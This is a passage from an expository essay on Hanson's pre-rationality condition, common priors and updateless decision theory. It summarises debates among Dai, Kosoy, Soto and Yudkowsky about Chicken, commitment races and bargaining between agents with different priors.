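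q_i(E | p_1, …, p_N) = p_i(E).

The agent's prior is what its wider beliefs, called its pre-prior, would imply once it learned which prior each agent had received. Different agents may have different pre-priors.

The right-hand side contains only agent i's own prior, so once the agent has accounted for that prior, the other agents' priors can give it no further information about anything else. Hanson illustrates this with two astronomers who have the same data but disagree about whether the universe is finite. Suppose one of them thinks that she and her colleague were just as likely to have had each other's priors, whatever the size of the universe. The condition then implies that the two priors must agree about the size. To go on disagreeing, she has to believe that her prior would have favoured a finite universe only where a finite universe was more likely, and that the same isn't true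 of her colleague's prior. In a later blog post, *Rationality Requires Common Priors*, Hanson summarises this as the belief that "my prior had special origins".

Such a belief is hard to reconcile with ordinary biology. Suppose there is a gene for optimism, and you inherited it from your mother while your sister inherited a gene for pessimism from your father. Under Mendel's rules, you and your sister had the same chance of inheriting either gene, whether or not optimism is justified. If you accept those rules and are pre-rational, that gene can't make your prior more optimistic than your sister's. Hanson allows that a prior might depend on the average genes of the species, since that would not make its members' priors differ. He makes a similar argument about attitudes that children copy from adults. He concludes that Bayesians who agree enough about where their priors came from must have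 the same prior.

If both agents agreed that their priors for Omega's coin came from a process unrelated to the coin, the condition would rule out at least one of those priors, but it wouldn't determine which. Two agents could satisfy it by both giving heads 50 per cent or by both giving heads 0.5 per cent.

### The wider beliefs need a prior too

Dai worked through a simple case on LessWrong in which a programmer tosses a coin to decide which of two priors to give an AI. Under one prior, a second coin has a 0.6 chance of landing heads, and under the other it has a 0.4 chance. The programmer assures the AI that the two coins are unrelated.

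Suppose the AI has the 0.6 prior. Its natural pre-prior gives the second coin a 0.6 chance of heads whichever way the programmer's toss came out. Pre-rationality would require that chance to be 0.6 if the AI received the optimistic prior and 0.4 if it received the pessimistic one, but the chance can't differ in this way if the coins are independent. So the AI isn't pre-rational, and Dai asked what it should do about that.

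Hanson suggested that the AI should change its prior to whatever its pre-prior recommends. Dai replied that the AI would get 0.6 back, and by the same reasoning a pessimistic AI would get 0.4 back. Each would conclude that the programmer should have given that AI's prior to both possible versions. Pre-rationality has moved the disagreement from the priors to the pre-priors, and we need a reason to prefer one pre-prior to another.

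*Confusions Concerning Pre-Rationality* finds Hanson's intuition about the robot persuasive but raises a related difficulty. We construct a pre-prior to state the pre-rationality condition. Real agents don't have one, so it's unclear why they should care what it implies. The essay compares the robot with one that cosmic rays occasionally hit, altering its beliefs. It seems sensible for a designer to program that robot to repair its beliefs when it finds evidence of a hit, but the designer has already decided which beliefs count as undamaged.

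In the comments, Hanson replied that nobody should expect a complete method for becoming rational, and that he was only adding one constraint to a collection. This is a fair defence of the condition, since the requirement of coherence doesn't determine which beliefs an incoherent person should change either. But we can use such a constraint to find that two priors are incompatible and still not know which one to keep.

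Agents might instead adopt the average of their priors. A commenter on *Confusions Concerning Pre-Rationality* imagined that everyone rolls a die at birth for each proposition and takes a tenth of the result as their prior probability. The average prior is then 0.35. Another participant pointed out that moving to the average reduces expected squared error. In this example, the reduction averages about 0.029 per proposition over the possible rolls, whether the proposition is true or false. The first commenter doubted that replacing one arbitrary number with another was worth the trouble. Averaging does reduce the error, but the die alone determines the value 0.35.

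Agents can also average their priors in more than one way. Suppose one agent gives heads a probability of 50 per cent and another gives it 0.001 per cent. An agent that adopted the ordinary average, about 25 per cent, would pay Omega. One that averaged the logarithms of the odds instead would get about 0.3 per cent and refuse.

Dai's own idea suits updateless agents better. The optimistic AI and the pessimistic AI it might have been can't communicate, but their situations mirror each other, so each can infer that if it moved to 0.5, the other would too. The optimistic AI calculates that its move from 0.6 to 0.5 would add 0.01 to its expected squared-error penalty, while the pessimistic AI's move from 0.4 to 0.5 would reduce that AI's penalty by 0.03. The optimistic AI therefore gains overall if it cares about both outcomes of the programmer's toss, and the same reasoning applies to the pessimistic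 AI.

This derives a compromise from the agents' own priors, without a neutral pre-prior. But it depends on the symmetry between those priors. If the programmer had chosen between 0.9 and 0.4, no single number would have stood out in the same way. Dai also wasn't sure that the agents need to change their priors, since UDT already lets different versions of an agent cooperate through their choice of policy.

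*Hansonian Pre-Rationality* describes an AI whose drunk programmer set its level of optimism, on a scale from −100 to +100, by hitting number keys at random. The AI learns to predict the world accurately, but the setting still biases its views about whatever it doesn't know. An updateless agent's prior can similarly bias how it treats branches that didn't happen. Changing the AI's setting to zero would correct the bias only if zero on that scale is the right level of optimism.

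### Must rational agents agree?

Economists have argued over whether to assume that all rational agents share a prior. Hanson reports that Robert Aumann defended the assumption by arguing that rational agents with the same information should have the same beliefs, but that Stephen Morris and Faruk Gul were not convinced. Hanson offers pre-rationality as a new argument for common priors, one that relies only on consistency among a single agent's beliefs.

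Whether people share a prior matters for ordinary disagreements. According to *Rationality Requires Common Priors*, Bayesians with a common prior can't "foresee to disagree". If you tell someone who shares your prior that you expect her future estimate to be too high, she will take your warning into account, and you can no longer expect it to be too high. If your priors differ, she can reasonably ignore the warning.

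That result concerns agents that update on what others tell them. Updateless agents have a simpler reason to want a common prior. If two of them share both a prior and values, they will rank every joint policy the same way, whatever each has observed. But they could still agree on a bad policy. Even if Aumann is right that all rational agents should have the same prior, we still have to find out which one, while on Morris and Gul's view equally rational agents may disagree forever about Omega.

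Hanson's argument also assumes that a prior is a belief about the world. Dai asked why the same reasoning shouldn't apply to utility functions, which genes also influence, and so require everyone to have the same values, which he took to be absurd. Hanson replied that beliefs are about the world, so they shouldn't change when only you change, whereas values are about you. This is a good answer if the weight on heads expresses a belief. If it instead expresses how much the agent cares about what happens after heads, as Dai was inclined to think, then an agent has no more reason to share its sister's prior than to share her tastes.

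Another commenter questioned whether we should always defer to the people we might have been. In the commenter's example, a lottery distributes kits for building AIs. Riana wins one and builds an AI that gives every lottery ticket a one-in-a-thousand chance of winning. If superstitious Sally had won the kit, her AI would have given her own tickets a one-in-ten chance. Hanson agreed that Riana's AI fails his pre-rationality condition, but the commenter thought it could reasonably regard Sally's AI as mistaken. Hanson said that his main target was disagreement among people who all accept that none of them is crazy. To use the condition this way, we first need some other standard for deciding which priors are crazy.

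### Chicken against a rock

In the discussion of *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever*, Kosoy uses the game of Chicken to argue against the idea that a prior could be justified by how well it works in practice. Suppose that when one driver goes straight and the other swerves, the first gets $10 and the second gets $0. If both swerve, each gets $4. If both go straight, each loses $100.

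Suppose your opponent is a rock with "straight" written on it. Any sensible decision theory recommends swerving. Now suppose that some ideal theory X determines a unique outcome in every game, and that two agents who follow X meet. Their situations are identical, so the outcome must treat them alike. The best they can do is toss a shared coin to decide who swerves, which gives each of them $5 on average. (Kosoy says that in a repeated game they could simply take turns.)

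| | Against a rock | Against a follower of X |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A rock gets | −$100 | $10 |
| A follower of X gets | $0 | $5 |

An agent facing a follower of X does better as a rock than by following X. Kosoy concludes that no theory can be ideal in this sense. She thinks we should therefore not be surprised, or fault a theory, if the outcome depends on the agents' priors and no prior is best.

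Which row is better depends on s, the share of rocks on the road. On average, a rock gets 10(1 − s) − 100s and a follower of X gets 5(1 − s), so the rock does better when s is below 1/21, or about 5 per cent.

Dai objected that a rock isn't a decision theory, so its success is no reason to switch theories. However, an updateless agent can behave just like the rock if its prior makes it confident enough that opponents will foresee its policy and swerve, so comparing the agent with the rock also means comparing priors.

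He was more troubled by a case in which both sides do follow a theory. Two agents follow UDT, and a third follows causal decision theory (CDT), choosing acts only by what they cause. The agents meet in random pairs, and each can cooperate or defect without knowing the other's type. If both cooperate, each gets $5, and if both defect, each gets $1. If only one defects, the defector gets $6 and the cooperator gets nothing. Each UDT agent has an even chance of meeting the other, so the two average $2.50 if they cooperate but would get only $1 if they both defected. They therefore cooperate, and the CDT agent, which always defects, gets $6. If it switched to UDT, all three would cooperate and it would get $5, so it has no reason to switch.

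One commenter thought this just shows that a small group can do well at the expense of a larger one. Dai answered that with two CDT agents and one UDT agent, the UDT agent has no such advantage. Both remarks suggest that an agent's success depends on the other agents' decision theories as well as its own.

### Starting high and coming down

Kosoy then described how agents with different priors might bargain. In her unpublished "haggling" model, each agent begins with its most optimistic hypotheses, those that would let it guarantee itself the highest payoff. When a hypothesis fails, the agent moves to a less optimistic one and so lowers its demands. Once some group of agents can guarantee all its members what they are asking for, that group fixes its strategy, and the rest keep lowering their demands. How fast an agent lowers its demands may depend on its prior, which affects how many hypotheses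 it has to rule out at each level of optimism. It also depends on how much the agent values the future, and perhaps on other features of how it learns.

A simplified example shows why the pace matters. Two agents are dividing $10, and each begins by demanding all of it. If both lower their demands by $1 a day, they settle on $5 each. If one lowers its demand by $1 a day and the other by $3, their demands become compatible after two and a half days, with the slower agent asking for $7.50 and the faster one for $2.50.

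Kosoy first said that her agents would reach Pareto efficient outcomes, meaning that nobody could do better without someone else doing worse. Later in the thread, she said that some of her thinking had been confused, and she corrected the claim. Two agents reach an efficient outcome if they lower their demands at a similar pace. If their paces differ greatly, one may fall back on what it can secure by itself before the other is ready to compromise. In the game of cooperating and defecting, that agent defects, the other's best response is to defect too, and each gets $1 when both could have had $5.

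With more than two agents, even identical ones can reach an inefficient outcome, because several different groups might form. Dai still expected identical agents to cooperate in the three-agent game. For agents with different paces, Dai had originally said that one might defect and exploit two cooperators, and later added that all three might defect.

In this model, a prior partly determines an agent's bargaining power. An agent wants a prior that makes it slow to compromise with opponents who compromise quickly, but not so slow that it misses deals with stubborn ones. Kosoy considered letting agents learn how hard to bargain, and found that this choice is itself a game of Chicken. She didn't know what would happen if one of her hagglers played Chicken against a CDT agent. Dai found her account of the three-agent game plausible if the mathematics worked out, but said that it left open how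 to choose the prior.

The model's agents also learn about each other over time, so its good outcomes would not carry over to updateless agents who meet only once. An updateless agent may commit before any bargaining starts.

### Committing too early

Soto thinks this is a serious danger when updateless agents meet. An opponent who foresees that you will respond sensibly can make you swerve, as a normal predictor could with open-minded Alice, so you may prefer to commit to going straight. Even thinking about your opponent can weaken your position, because you may realise that it will go straight and so have a reason to swerve. You might therefore want to commit before thinking much. People call the resulting contest a commitment race.

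Suppose an agent believes that its opponent will notice its commitment and swerve with probability d, and that otherwise they will crash. In our game, the expected value of committing is then 10d − 100(1 − d) dollars. If the agent expects to get nothing by waiting, it should commit when d is above 10/11, or about 91 per cent. Now suppose two agents meet, and each has a prior that sets d at 95 per cent. Each commits, expecting to make $4.50, and loses $100 when they crash. Both followed the best policy by their own priors, but those priors were badly wrong about the opponent.

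Yudkowsky replied to Soto that learning is just responding to new information as your past self would have wanted, so being updateless doesn't mean refusing to learn or fearing information. On his view, an agent that learns this way can't lose by learning something unless another agent perversely punishes it for knowing, and the punisher should lose by doing so.

Soto agreed that an updateless agent can adopt a policy that responds to information, and said he had called such agents scared partly for illustration. He worried that agents with different priors may adopt incompatible policies, because each has to use its prior to decide in advance which information to respond to. He compared them to people who insist on different ideas of fairness, and said he had seen no convincing argument that most superintelligences would have priors that let them coordinate.

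As Soto understands him, Yudkowsky expects superintelligences to be clever enough to find efficient agreements. Soto replies that more intelligence helps with tasks of fixed difficulty, such as beating a human at Go, but doesn't obviously help with beating a copy of yourself. Cleverer agents can find better ways to cooperate, but also better ways to take a little more than their share.

Yudkowsky is right that an agent with a given prior never expects to do worse by having more information, if it can choose its policy in advance and nobody penalises it for knowing. But this claim is about one agent's expectations, and the two agents in the crash could both accept it. To avoid the crash, at least one would need a more accurate prior about the other, and Yudkowsky doesn't explain in his reply how it would get one.

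Another commenter proposed a way to discourage bullies. If your opponent has committed to going straight, you sometimes go straight too, just often enough that the opponent would have done better to share a coin toss with you. If you go straight with probability r, the bully expects 10(1 − r) − 100r dollars. This is less than the $5 from a shared coin toss if r is above 1/22, or about 4.5 per cent.

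The policy works against opponents who chose to commit because they expected you to give way. Against a real rock, it loses about $4.55 on average and gains nothing. Suppose that all strategic opponents would bully you if you always gave way, but would share a coin toss if you used this policy. The policy is then worthwhile only if strategic opponents make up more than about 48 per cent of those you might meet. Whether to resist therefore depends on your prior, which resistance was supposed to help us judge. Soto added that other agents might have their own ideas about fairness and punish you for yours.

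### How far success can serve as a test

Some tests of success assume nothing about who the other agents are. One such test is whether an agent gets at least as much as it can guarantee itself no matter what the others do. Kosoy's hagglers pass this test. In Chicken, the guaranteed amount is $0. But an agent that cared only about this guarantee would always swerve, so everyone could exploit it. It would also refuse to pay Omega, like any agent that looks only at the worst case.

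A more promising test is how an agent would do against a copy of itself, with the same prior and the same way of choosing. The agents that gave their opponents a 95 per cent chance of swerving fail badly. Each would go straight, as would its copy, so its prior is wrong about agents like itself. We can see this without knowing how common such agents are. The test gives us a reason to reject some priors, though it matters less to an agent that will never meet anyone like itself.

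This test doesn't rank the priors that pass it. Agents that pay Omega and agents that refuse can both share a coin toss with their copies in Chicken, since how they weigh Omega's coin has nothing to do with how they play Chicken. To compare the remaining priors by how well they do against *other* agents, we have to assign weights to those agents, and these weights are part of a prior. Doing well against others can therefore help exclude priors, but it can't select one without assumptions about who the others are.

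Asking which priors survive doesn't remove the need for such assumptions. Soto suggests that agents that commit boldly might win a great deal in a few worlds and be ruined in many others, so that cautious agents last longer. He also notes that agents that always adapt might lose most of their resources to those that exploit them. Which kind survives depends on the mixture of agents and on how much damage their conflicts do. Even if we knew which priors tend to survive in our world, an updateless agent would have to decide how much weight to give worlds where different priors survive.

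A participant in the discussion of *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever* proposed that an agent make commitments before it knows whom it will face or even what it wants. In this thought experiment, the agent has just woken up, and its utility function is in a sealed envelope. Before opening the envelope, it can commit to cooperating with every other agent in the same situation, which the participant thought would probably raise everyone's expected utility. The proposal resembles Hanson's pre-prior, extended to values as well as beliefs. It would give agents with different aims a reason to cooperate. But to judge whether the commitment is worth making, the agent still needs a prior over which other agents are in its situation and what they might value.
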